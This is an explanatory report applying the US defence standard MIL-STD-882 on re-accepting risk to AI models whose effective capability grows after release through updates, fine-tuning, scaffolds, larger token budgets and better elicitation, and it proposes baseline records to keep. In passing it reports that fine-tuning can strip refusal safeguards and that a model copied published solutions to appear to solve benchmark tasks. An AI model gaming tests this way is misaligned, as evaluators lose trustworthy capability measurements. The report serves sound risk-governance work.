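# Re-accepting risk when an AI model's capabilities change after deployment

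## What MIL-STD-882 accepts and what reopens the decision

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorised person to let a system operate with a stated remaining risk. Few useful machines are free of danger, so someone has to take responsibility for the risk that remains after engineers have done what they can. The decision rests on what people knew about the system at the time. If the system, its use or the knowledge of its risk changes later, the decision may no longer fit the facts, and the authority has to make a new one, called a re-acceptance.

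A developer tests an AI model, judges its risk tolerable and releases it. Over the following months, users connect the model to new tools, other companies train it further, and researchers find prompts that draw out abilities the developer's tests missed. The model can then do more than it could at release, sometimes without any change to its parameters. AI developers and regulators have begun to write rules about who must reassess the risk and when. The US Department of Defense already has a worked-out procedure for its own equipment in a standard called MIL-STD-882.

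### The standard and its vocabulary

MIL-STD-882 governs system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for ways a system could hurt people or destroy property and tries to address them before harm occurs. *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a GlobalSpec catalogue record, dates the first edition to July 1969. The current edition, MIL-STD-882E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which the department amended lightly in 2023. It covers hardware and software from design through testing and use to disposal. The standard binds contractors through their contracts. If a contract calls for the standard but names no specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory.

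MIL-STD-882 defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, damage or loss. For example, a fuel line that rubs against a bracket is a hazard, and the fire it may cause is a mishap. The word "unintentionally" fits such a fire better than it fits a criminal's deliberate use of an AI model. Severity measures how bad the mishap would be, in four categories from Negligible to Catastrophic, and a single death is enough for Catastrophic. Probability measures how likely the mishap is, in five grades from Improbable to Frequent, with a sixth for eliminated hazards. Risk combines severity and probability, and a matrix assigns each combination a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

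MIL-STD-882 sets out eight steps, some of which may be repeated. The programme manager (the government official responsible for the system) and the contractor first write down how they will manage hazards. They then identify the hazards, rate the risk of each, list possible countermeasures, put the chosen ones in place and check that they work. Next, an authorised official accepts the risk. In the eighth step, which continues for the life of the system, the programme office watches for new hazards and changes in the old ones. A database called the hazard tracking system records all of this, including every acceptance.

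### What an acceptance covers

MIL-STD-882 defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. It sets no numerical threshold, so whether a risk is acceptable depends on who decides, what information they have, and which system they are judging.

Paragraph 4.3.7 requires the authority to accept the known risks before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to them. Higher risks need a higher-ranking official, and for Serious and High risks a representative of the users must formally concur first. The paragraph also entitles the government to a copy of the system configuration and the documents that supported the decision, which it keeps for the life of the system. Re-acceptance depends on these records, because without them nobody could tell years later whether the system in the field is still the one the official agreed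 to.

A hazard can have three risk ratings. Initial risk is the first assessment, which stays fixed as a reference. Target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach once all the countermeasures are in place. Event risk is the hazard's risk for a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test, a demonstration or the system's entry into service. Because event risk applies to one configuration and one event, a system may need several risk acceptances in its lifetime, as a note to paragraph 4.3.7 allows.

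In *MIL-STD-882E*, written for an industry conference a few months after edition E of the standard appeared, Karen Gill of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton wrote that an acceptance is valid for a given system configuration, operational parameters and environment (Gill, 2012). This is her reading of the department's acquisition policy and a draft guidebook, and does not appear in the standard itself. It goes a little further than the standard's definition of event risk, which mentions only the configuration and the event. It is still a natural reading, because the standard defines a system as something that performs a designated function "within a stated environment" and counts personnel, data and services among the system's parts. For example, an official who accepts the risk of a vehicle on paved roads has not obviously accepted the risk of using it in a river.

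Gill applied the principle to the stages of a programme. Before each test, or series of tests with the same configuration and environment, the programme reviews the plan for hazards and the authority accepts the risks. When the system enters service, the authority accepts each risk at its current level, which may be worse than the target. A safeguard that engineers have designed but not yet installed and verified does not lower the assessed level.

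The same thinking shaped the wording of edition E. In a companion talk on the eight steps, Gill (2012), also in *MIL-STD-882E*, compared the new edition with edition D and found the fundamentals unchanged, though the last two steps had new names. In edition D, the authority reviewed and accepted "residual mishap risk", and the programme then tracked it. Edition E dropped the term "residual risk", meaning the risk left after safeguards are in place, and Gill linked its removal to the policy on when officials must accept risks. The old term suggests a risk that someone accepts once, at the end of development, whereas an event risk needs a decision each time the event or the configuration is new.

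### Three grounds for reopening the decision

A risk acceptance can become outdated because the design changed, the use changed, or people learned something new. The triggers in paragraphs 4.3.7 and 4.3.8 of the standard (the events that oblige someone to reassess an accepted risk) fit these three categories fairly well, although the standard does not group them this way. The vehicle and AI examples in the table are illustrations.

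| What changed | Items in the standard | Example from a vehicle | Example from an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design | Hardware, software | The maker fits a different brake | The developer trains the model further |
| The use | Users, interfaces, missions | The army starts towing heavy loads with it | A customer connects the model to tools that let it act |
| The knowledge | Mishap data, system health data, user feedback, experience with similar systems | Reports of brake fires come in | Researchers get more out of the model than the developer's tests did |

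Design changes are the familiar case. Engineers propose them in writing, and a board approves them. Under Task 304, an optional task in MIL-STD-882, the contractor reviews the proposals for their effect on safety. The standard's rule covers more than design changes, and the rest of it matters most for AI models.

Suppose an army truck has a brake that can overheat and start a fatal fire. When the truck entered service, engineers rated the probability as Remote, which for a possible death gives a risk level of Serious. In the second year, several trucks catch fire, so the engineers correct the probability to Occasional, which raises the risk level to High. The truck, its drivers and its routes have not changed, but the decision reopens because the official had accepted only a Serious risk.

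The decision can be reopened without a mishap. Paragraph 4.3.7 lists mishap reports, user feedback, experience with similar systems "or other sources", so the list is open-ended. Gill writes that a deficiency report or "some other mechanism" may show that the original risk assessment was incorrect. The reason to reopen the decision is that the authority based it on a rating now known to be wrong.

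Better elicitation belongs here. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Suppose a developer's testers failed to get a model through a dangerous task, the developer released the model based on that result, and another team later succeeded with the same parameters and a cleverer prompt. The model had the ability at release, so the first rating was too low from the start, just as the truck's was. A rule that reopened the decision only after design changes would miss this case, because the model had not changed. Experience with similar systems is also relevant to AI, since a technique that draws a hidden ability out of one model is a reason to try it on others.

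Publishing a prompting technique can increase the risk as well as reveal it, whereas learning that the truck's brake overheats does not make the brake any hotter. The developer learns what the model can do, and every user gains the means to make the model do it. Either the new knowledge or the change in use would be enough to reopen the decision. Whether the technique is public still matters when rating the new risk, because an ability that only a specialist team can draw out is less likely to cause harm than one that anybody can draw out with a technique copied from a web page.

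The people who manage risk also have to learn of changes. Paragraph 4.3.8 requires procedures for this and gives one example, including risk staff in the configuration control process, where engineers approve design changes. That works well for a new brake but much less well for a discovery, which does not arrive as a change request. For discoveries, the paragraph relies more loosely on effective communication between the programme office and the users. Unlike a military programme, the developer of a public AI model mostly does not know who its users are.

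### How much worse the risk has to be

Paragraphs 4.3.7 and 4.3.8 both require a new acceptance for a new hazard, but their thresholds differ for known hazards. Paragraph 4.3.8 requires one only if the hazard's risk level is higher than in the earlier assessment. Paragraph 4.3.7 requires one if the risk itself, rather than its level, is "higher or lower than previously recognized".

Paragraphs 4.3.7 and 4.3.8 differ more than they seem to, because the four risk levels are broad. For a mishap that could kill, the matrix rates Occasional, Probable and Frequent all as High. If the truck's brake fires go from Occasional to Frequent, the risk level stays High, and the programme would have to seek a new decision under 4.3.7 but not under 4.3.8. Gill used the narrower test and called for a new acceptance when a risk level increases, which saves paperwork. But both paragraphs are in the mandatory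 part of the standard, and nothing in 4.3.8 cancels the broader duty in 4.3.7, so the stricter reading is sounder.

When a risk's rating falls, someone with authority should have agreed that the lower rating is right, because a more junior official may be entitled to decide about the risk next time and the programme has an argument for dropping a safeguard.

Neither paragraph sets a deadline for accepting a risk that turns out to be higher once the system is in service. Gill's deadline is that the authority must accept the increased risk before people continue to be exposed to it. The alternative is to "ground the fleet", which military users generally find unacceptable because they have missions to carry out.

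### Change 1 and the unfinished revision F

The wording discussed so far dates from 2012. The department issued an amendment, Change 1, on 27 September 2023, and GlobalSpec lists that version as active and most current. Lori Hales, also of Booz Allen Hamilton, described the amendment to the same annual conference a month later in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). According to Hales, its purpose was to bring in the department's new policy on civilian harm. It added a definition of civilian harm, put the policy among the examples of requirements that a programme must identify, and mentioned the subject in the foreword. The remaining minor edits tidied two introductory paragraphs and replaced references to one acquisition instruction, DoDI 5000.02, with references to the whole 5000 series. That last edit is relevant to the acceptance rules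 because those instructions name the officials who may accept each level of risk. Hales listed no changes to the grounds for reopening an acceptance.

A full revision, edition F, has been in preparation for almost six years. The headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command drafted one in January 2021, in good part because of AI. Christopher Green, a Navy safety specialist who spoke in a personal capacity, showed part of the draft's cover letter in a 2023 talk. As quoted in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), the letter said that safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, that this assumption no longer held, and that edition E was "woefully lacking" on machine learning and AI. Green noted that edition E has no guidance on AI. The draft revision added AI to the process for assuring software safety and defined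 some AI safety tasks for contractors. It also included an unfinished index, its main AI tool, meant to show how critical an AI function is and therefore how rigorously the contractor must examine it.

The draft did not become the standard. In February 2021 the department decided to set up a joint working group, whose first task was to find out whether a non-government standard could replace MIL-STD-882. The group identified 31 candidates and found one worth a full evaluation, GEIA-STD-0010 from the engineering society SAE International, but rejected it in December 2022. One shortcoming Hales reported was that the industry standard did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard. The working group had listed a formal requirement for risk acceptance as essential, so any successor to edition E will very probably keep one.

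By October 2024 the group's technical members had found 62 gaps in edition E. DeLuca and Vega (2024), who work in the department's research and engineering office, wrote in *MIL-STD-882E* that the Air Force planned to publish revision F as a first increment and then determine the next, revision G. The plan depended on a recommendation from the working group and approval by the department's standardization council. A safety-rules supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May still refers to MIL-STD-882E. The office DeLuca and Vega work for does not dispute the need for further work, and on its system safety page the Department of Defense calls it "imperative" to develop the discipline further for autonomous systems and AI.

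The standard currently has no rules written specifically for AI, but its general rules apply to it. Its definition of software includes computer data as well as instructions, and commercial products as well as purpose-built ones. A language model that a contractor buys and builds into a defence system therefore falls under paragraphs 4.3.7 and 4.3.8 like any other component. A company that sells the same model to the public has no duty under the standard, but it could still record what risks it accepted and decide again when the design, the use or the available knowledge changes.

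To do that, the company would need to know what configuration it had accepted. For a truck, the configuration is a list of parts and software versions, which an inspector can compare with the vehicle. One difficulty Green listed is that AI systems may learn and change during operation, but the problem arises even with a model that never changes after release. A model's effective capability is what it can do with the tools, prompts, training and computing effort its users bring to it. If the configuration is only the model's parameters, an acceptance could remain formally valid for years while effective capability keeps rising. If the configuration includes everything users attach to the model, it changes every day, and no acceptance would last a week. A usable definition would have to fall somewhere between these two.

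## How a released model becomes more capable

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers set during training, and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. After release, its effective capability can rise in five ways: the developer updates it, someone fine-tunes it, someone builds scaffolding around it, users let it use more computation for each answer, or people find better ways to draw out its abilities. Fine-tuning and some updates change the parameters, but the other three leave them unchanged.

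### Compute-equivalent gain

Forecasters of AI progress long focused mainly on the vast amount of computation, or compute, used to train leading models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed "post-training enhancements", which improve a model after that training. These include fine-tuning, tools, prompting, scaffolding and methods of choosing among several candidate answers. Researchers had measured the gains on different tests, and ten points on a mathematics test may not be equivalent to ten points on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

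To calculate the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement, an analyst measures the enhanced score of a model trained with compute C, then estimates C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the enhancement. The gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the enhanced model does as well as an unenhanced one trained with five times the compute.

Toolformer, one of the surveyed systems, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. The original training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the fine-tuning added about 10¹⁹, roughly a thousandth as much. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer with its tools beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. That is about 20 times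 as many operations as the smaller model's original training, and because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, the gain on those tests is above 20. On question answering, the same method gave a gain above 7. In translation, the model showed no significant improvement even though it could call a translation system, so the gain was 1.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many were above 20. InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned on human examples and preferences, was the most extreme, with a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000. At the lower figure, many organisations could afford to fine-tune a model that very few could afford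 to train.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. The figures are also out of date, because developers now build instruction training, tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models before release, and a user in 2026 cannot get the same gain by adding them again. The figures are better evidence that cheap changes can greatly improve a model than of how much a current model can still improve.

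### The developer's updates

A developer may update a hosted model by replacing its parameters while keeping the product's name. It may also change the standing instructions, tools or usage limits without changing the parameters. In both cases the developer knows what it changed, and it can restore the old version as long as it has kept it.

Customers may not notice when a model changes. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five commercial models and found that the plain names of two were aliases for dated versions. Starace specified the dated versions to make sure the model stayed the same throughout the experiment. A Google preview model had no dated version to specify, and Starace listed this as a risk for anyone trying to reproduce the results.

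Comparing successive models in the same scaffold gives a rough idea of how much new parameters can improve performance. In one simple scaffold for software repair, the success rate rose from 52.8% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). These are separate products from different tiers of Anthropic's range, so a routine update would normally add less than this 24-point gain.

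A newer model can also do worse on some tasks even when its average score is higher. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. A developer that reassesses an updated model therefore has to look at each hazard separately, because the risk from one hazard can rise while the risk from another falls, even if the overall score improves.

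### Fine-tuning by the developer or by others

Fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's parameters, adjust some of them, or add a small trained module and leave the rest unchanged. Someone who added a separate module can undo the change by removing it, but someone who retrained the whole model needs a copy of the original. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 ways of adapting a trained model and records what each one changes, how long the change lasts and how much of the model it affects.

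Developers fine-tune their own models, and some let customers do so on the developer's servers, where the developer runs the training, can inspect the data and can withdraw the result. Anyone who has downloaded the parameters of an open-weight model can train it further on their own machines. The original developer learns of this only if whoever did the training chooses to publish, and cannot recall the copies.

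The best measurements come from the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser, using recordings of people doing the same. Using eight times as many recordings improved the answers more than moving from a 13-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter one. The survey puts that gain as equivalent to about 13 times the training compute, for fine-tuning that used around 0.01% of the original compute. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to about 5 times the training compute on science and engineering tests and more than 67 times on mathematics tests, but it used around 10% of the original compute.

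In another technique from the survey, researchers fine-tuned a small model on detailed explanations written by a larger one and obtained a gain of about 10 on a range of tests. The larger model does not have to exist when the small one is released. Someone could train an open-weight model from 2024 on explanations from a model that appeared in 2026, so how capable the old model can become depends partly on how good the newest models are.

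Compute is a poor guide to the size of these effects. None of the fine-tuning in the survey used more than about a tenth of the original training compute. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI set their threshold for modifications at one third of that compute. Afdideh and colleagues cite the scholars Hacker and Holweg, who object that such a threshold may miss techniques that change behaviour substantially with very little compute.

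Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, such as a model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests. If the original model refused every request of a certain kind and a tuned copy refuses none, the copy's effective capability on those requests rises from zero to the model's full existing ability, even if tuning added no knowledge or skill. If the decision to accept the risk relied mainly on refusals, this is a bigger change than most of the gains in the 2023 survey.

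### Scaffolding and tools

Scaffolding changes the software around a model without changing the model itself. It can include a command line, file editing, web search, memory that outlasts one conversation, written guidance for particular jobs, calls to other models, and a vote among several attempts, according to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues' study of its effects. Developers, customers and hobbyists all write scaffolds. The developer of a hosted model sees the requests that a customer's scaffold sends, but not the program that writes them or what it does with the replies. Any one user can stop using a scaffold, but a published one stays available, often for use with other models too.

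Changing a model's scaffold can change its score by tens of percentage points. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking, runs models in more than one scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a gap of about 44 points between scaffolds for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. GPT-5.4 did better in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool for its own models.

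Starace tried to measure the effect under controlled conditions, with predictions registered in advance. Five models made three attempts at each of 139 questions in each of three scaffolds. The questions came from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and reading files. One scaffold was a plain loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The other two separated planning from execution, and one of these also had the model review its own progress. When runs spoiled by a software defect are excluded, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart on the harder questions. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points. The plain loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may account for part of the difference.

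Other comparisons found almost no gain from changing the scaffold. METR, a non-profit, estimates an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes humans. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), two commercial coding tools did no better than METR's own simple scaffolds, which sceptics had suspected of holding the models back. When METR resampled its results at random, Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's plain-loop scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's other scaffold in 14.5%. On AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved a model's best score out of three runs by at most 0.035.

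The largest of these comparisons, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the 34- and 44-point gaps compare a scaffold that suits the model and the task with one that does not, whereas METR compared scaffolds that all worked well. The software tasks also left little room for improvement, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of them in every scaffold. A developer that has tested with one good scaffold has probably found most of the capabilities that ordinary users will find on similar tasks, but it can only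 tell whether the scaffold was good by trying others.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models gain less from better scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that in software repair, a better scaffold raised GPT-4o's score from 23.2% to 38.8% but Claude Opus 4.5's only from 76.8% to 77.6%. Starace had predicted the same pattern, but Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models in the experiment, gained the most on the harder questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the advantage of the best outside scaffolds over a minimal one on a software test peaked in late 2024, at almost 40% in average success rate, and has since shown signs of shrinking. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds matter less now or whether the test had become too easy to show a difference.

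Scaffolds also change how much a task costs. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another, with nearly the same success rate. Developers measure and charge for use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Using the leaderboard data, Gundlach and colleagues found cases in which a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one for about a hundredth of the price. People are likely to attempt a harmful task more often when it costs so much less, which raises the probability of harm.

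A new tool can also let a model attempt kinds of tasks that it could not attempt alone. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-4 that looked up procedures, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and carried out chemical syntheses. They calculated no compute-equivalent gain for it, since a model without access to equipment cannot do laboratory work however much training it has had. In MIL-STD-882 terms, connecting a model to such equipment may create a new hazard as well as raise a known risk.

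### More computing effort per answer

A user can also get more out of a model, without changing its parameters or scaffold, by letting it work for longer or try more often. Developers that host a model count tokens for billing, so they can see heavy use and set limits, although a customer may spread the work over several accounts. No outsider can see or limit how long someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

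AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which almost any attacker could afford.

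The later AISI analysis converted such results into time horizons, here the length of cyber task that a model completes with 80% probability. When the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimate for the best models increased from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and for one recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a bigger budget than older ones. An allowance for unmeasured ability that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

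The effect varies widely by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one condition the software showed the model whether each answer was right, and in the other it only acknowledged the answer. The gains listed below are averages over all six models and both conditions.

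| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 tokens | 10 million | 0.3 points |

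The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small because evaluators already allowed a generous token budget. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than six-hundredfold. AISI's explanation is that extra effort helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can see whether its code runs or its attack on a computer gets in, but it gets no such signal when it advises a patient. If that is right, cyber risk is among the risks most sensitive to the budget, and a cyber test result means little unless the record gives the number of tokens allowed.

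A fall in the price per token also raises a model's effective capability, because ordinary users can then afford token budgets that only a wealthy organisation could afford at release. This happens even if nobody has altered the model, written a scaffold or discovered anything about it.

### Better elicitation of an unchanged model

The best-known case of better elicitation is the discovery that language models solve more problems if the prompt includes a few examples of step-by-step reasoning. On two sets of mathematical word problems, adding such examples improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did, without any change to the model itself. Davidson and colleagues count this as a gain of about 9.

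Anyone with access to a model can discover a technique that makes it more capable. The developer may notice the technique in traffic on its own servers, but more often learns of it when somebody publishes it. The developer can then block the known prompts or retrain the model, which is an update with its own effects, but people will still know the technique. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't block prompts on copies that other people run.

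How much capability further elicitation adds depends on how hard the first testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR study in which, on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. METR's comparison of scaffolds two years later found no similar gain. The two results are compatible, because by 2026 METR had spent years improving its methods, which left less for a second team to find. A developer that made one hurried attempt before release should expect more surprises than one whose testers worked for months, even if both recorded the same score.

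### An ability gained or an ability discovered

Suppose a model failed a dangerous task before release and passes it a year later. Either the system has gained an ability or people have discovered one it already had, and the test result is the same in both cases.

Sometimes a model's score rises because a faulty test was corrected, even though the model is no more capable. One task in a widely used software test required agents to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden check required each name without its ".app" ending, which the instructions never mentioned, and every system failed. After Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions, all five systems in their comparison solved the task. Errors can also make scores too high. While preparing the new version, Dan and colleagues caught a leading model copying published solutions from the internet on 351 tasks that it appeared to have solved,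 and only 237 of those successes held up after they cut off its access.

In less obvious cases, it helps to ask whether the people who had access to the model at release could have done the task with it, using the money, tools and methods available at the time. If so, the ability was already there to be discovered; if not, the system has gained it since. Most of the jump from 2 hours to 14 in AISI's cyber tests counts as discovery, because a run cost about $10 and many users could have paid for the larger budget on the first day. If a run had cost $10,000 at release and the price had since fallen to $10, most users would have gained the ability through the price cut.

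When people discover an ability that a system has had since release, the developer has to review the whole period since then, because the higher risk was there throughout. If the system gained the ability later, the original risk rating may have been correct when the authority accepted it, and the developer needs to review only the period since the change.

Researchers disagree about how to classify gains from better scaffolding. Davidson and colleagues treat a scaffold as improving the AI system's capabilities. Starace treats a score from any single scaffold as an estimate that depends on that scaffold, so a better result with another one is partly a correction. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list improved scaffolding among changes in the outside threat that can call for new safeguards "even if model capabilities remain constant".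 Each view fits some cases. An evaluator who used a poor scaffold when better ones were freely available measured badly, but it isn't an error to miss a scaffold invented a year later. In both cases, effective capability rises when users adopt the better scaffold.

### Which ground for reopening applies

An acceptance can be reopened because of a change in design, use or knowledge. These three grounds cover all five routes, but several routes fit more than one. New parameters are a design change. Switching on web search for an existing model changes its design from the engineer's point of view and its use from the customer's. Fine-tuning an open-weight model changes the design of the tuned copy but not the developer's original, so whether the original acceptance has to be reopened depends on whether it covered what others might turn the model into. Who is responsible for such copies is a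 separate question.

Scaffolding is a change of use if a customer writes it, and a change of design if the developer sells it as part of the product. A larger budget is also a change of use, unless users could have afforded it at release. In that case the tests were inadequate, and the change is one of knowledge. Better elicitation starts as a change of knowledge and becomes a change of use as well when the technique spreads. Any one of these three grounds is enough to require reassessment, even if people disagree about which one applies. The label matters more when an organisation's rules require a review only after design changes, because most of the routes in the table can then raise the risk without triggering one.

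| Route | What physically changes | Who causes it | Can the developer see it? | Can it be undone? | Ground for reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's update | Parameters, or the software and settings around them | The developer | Yes | Yes, if the developer keeps the old version | Design; arguably use if only tools or limits change |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Parameters of a copy, or an added module | The developer or a customer | Yes | Yes, by withdrawing the tuned version | Design |
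| Fine-tuning of an open-weight model | Parameters of a copy, or an added module | Anyone who has downloaded the model | Only if the person publishes it | Not by the developer | Design of the copy; disputable for the original |
| Scaffolding and tools | Software around the model | Customers, outside programmers or the developer | Partly on its own servers; not on other people's machines | By each user, but a published scaffold stays available | Use; design if the developer supplies it |
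| More computing effort per answer | Length or number of runs | Users, helped by falling prices | Mostly on its own servers; not on other people's machines | By a usage limit on its own servers only | Use; knowledge if users could already afford it at release |
| Better elicitation | Nothing | Researchers, testers and users | Often only after publication | No, though the developer can block known prompts on its own servers | Knowledge; also use once the technique spreads |

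## Recording what was accepted

To notice that a system has changed, someone has to compare it with its baseline, which is the recorded configuration, conditions of use and evidence that the acceptance was based on. An AI developer has to record what it controls, such as the model's parameters and standing instructions, and what it assumed about things it doesn't control, such as scaffolds built by other people.

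Research on safety cases offers a starting point. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases have become prominent in the policies of leading AI developers. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the scope of a safety case should include three things:

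- a detailed specification of the system and of how the developer will deploy it
- the later changes that the case already covers, and those that need an updated case
- any other limits, such as an expiry date, an assumption that a safeguard will hold, or an excluded use like medical diagnosis

The list of changes that will reopen the decision to accept the risk goes beyond the records that MIL-STD-882 requires a programme to keep. The developer has to decide what goes on it before release, when there is less pressure to approve a change without proper scrutiny.

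### The fields of a baseline

The fields below cover the five routes to higher effective capability, together with the safeguards, users and uses that the authority had in mind.

| Field | What to write down | A change that could otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version released, and the version tested if it was different | New parameters appear under the same product name |
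| System prompt | The full text of the developer's standing instructions | An edit lets the model discuss a subject it used to avoid |
| Scaffold | The software around the model, with its version | The model gains a memory that outlasts one conversation |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool, and what the model may do with it unsupervised | Permission to read files becomes permission to alter them |
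| Computing budget | Tokens, attempts and time per task, both in tests and in use | The token limit rises tenfold |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters and monitoring, with their test results | A filter becomes less strict |
| User groups | Who has access, and by what route | Access widens from vetted companies to the public |
| Permitted uses | The uses that the decision covers and excludes | A coding assistant starts to run a company's network |
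| Elicitation effort | The testers' methods, time, money and transcripts | Outsiders succeed with a method the testers never tried |

Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 hacking tasks. The model solves three, and the responsible official accepts the risk. The testers stopped each run at 2 million tokens, but nobody recorded that limit. Eight months later, customers complain that long programming jobs break off halfway, so the product team raises the limit to 20 million tokens. An engineer compares the system with the recorded baseline and finds the same parameters, system prompt, scaffold and tools, so nobody reassesses the risk.

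An outside team then reports that the model solves nine of the 40 tasks. The developer can't tell whether the outsiders wrote a better prompt or let the model run longer, so it doesn't know how much of the past year it has to review. If the testers had recorded their limit, the product team's request would have stood out as a tenfold change in one field.

Elicitation effort is the hardest field to fill in, because no single number describes how hard people tried. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) say the effort required depends on the attacker. Modest elicitation may be enough if the worry is an unskilled criminal. For a sophisticated attacker, evaluators should try prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and keep going until the model no longer fails for incidental reasons and further work brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues also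 want independent reviewers to see the elicitation report and the transcripts of individual runs.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on how well they justified their elicitation methods. OpenAI received 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%. No company scored above 50% for explaining how post-training enhancements enter its assessment of capabilities, and seven scored 10% or less. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's testers may do more than it has committed to in writing.

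### Inability arguments

The baseline should also state why the authority found the risk acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the model cannot cause one given the measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model behaves well even though it could do harm. A deference argument is that credible AI advisers vouch for the system. When Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024, developers relied mostly on inability arguments, often without spelling them out.

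Goemans and colleagues worked through one such argument about hacking. It begins with a specific danger, such as a model helping a person without technical training attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice". The evaluators choose tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. They set a pass mark by measuring or estimating how well apprentices do on these tasks. If the model, or a person using it, scores below the mark, the evaluators conclude that the model does not pose this danger. The danger should be among the easiest ways to do harm, since a model that can't help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

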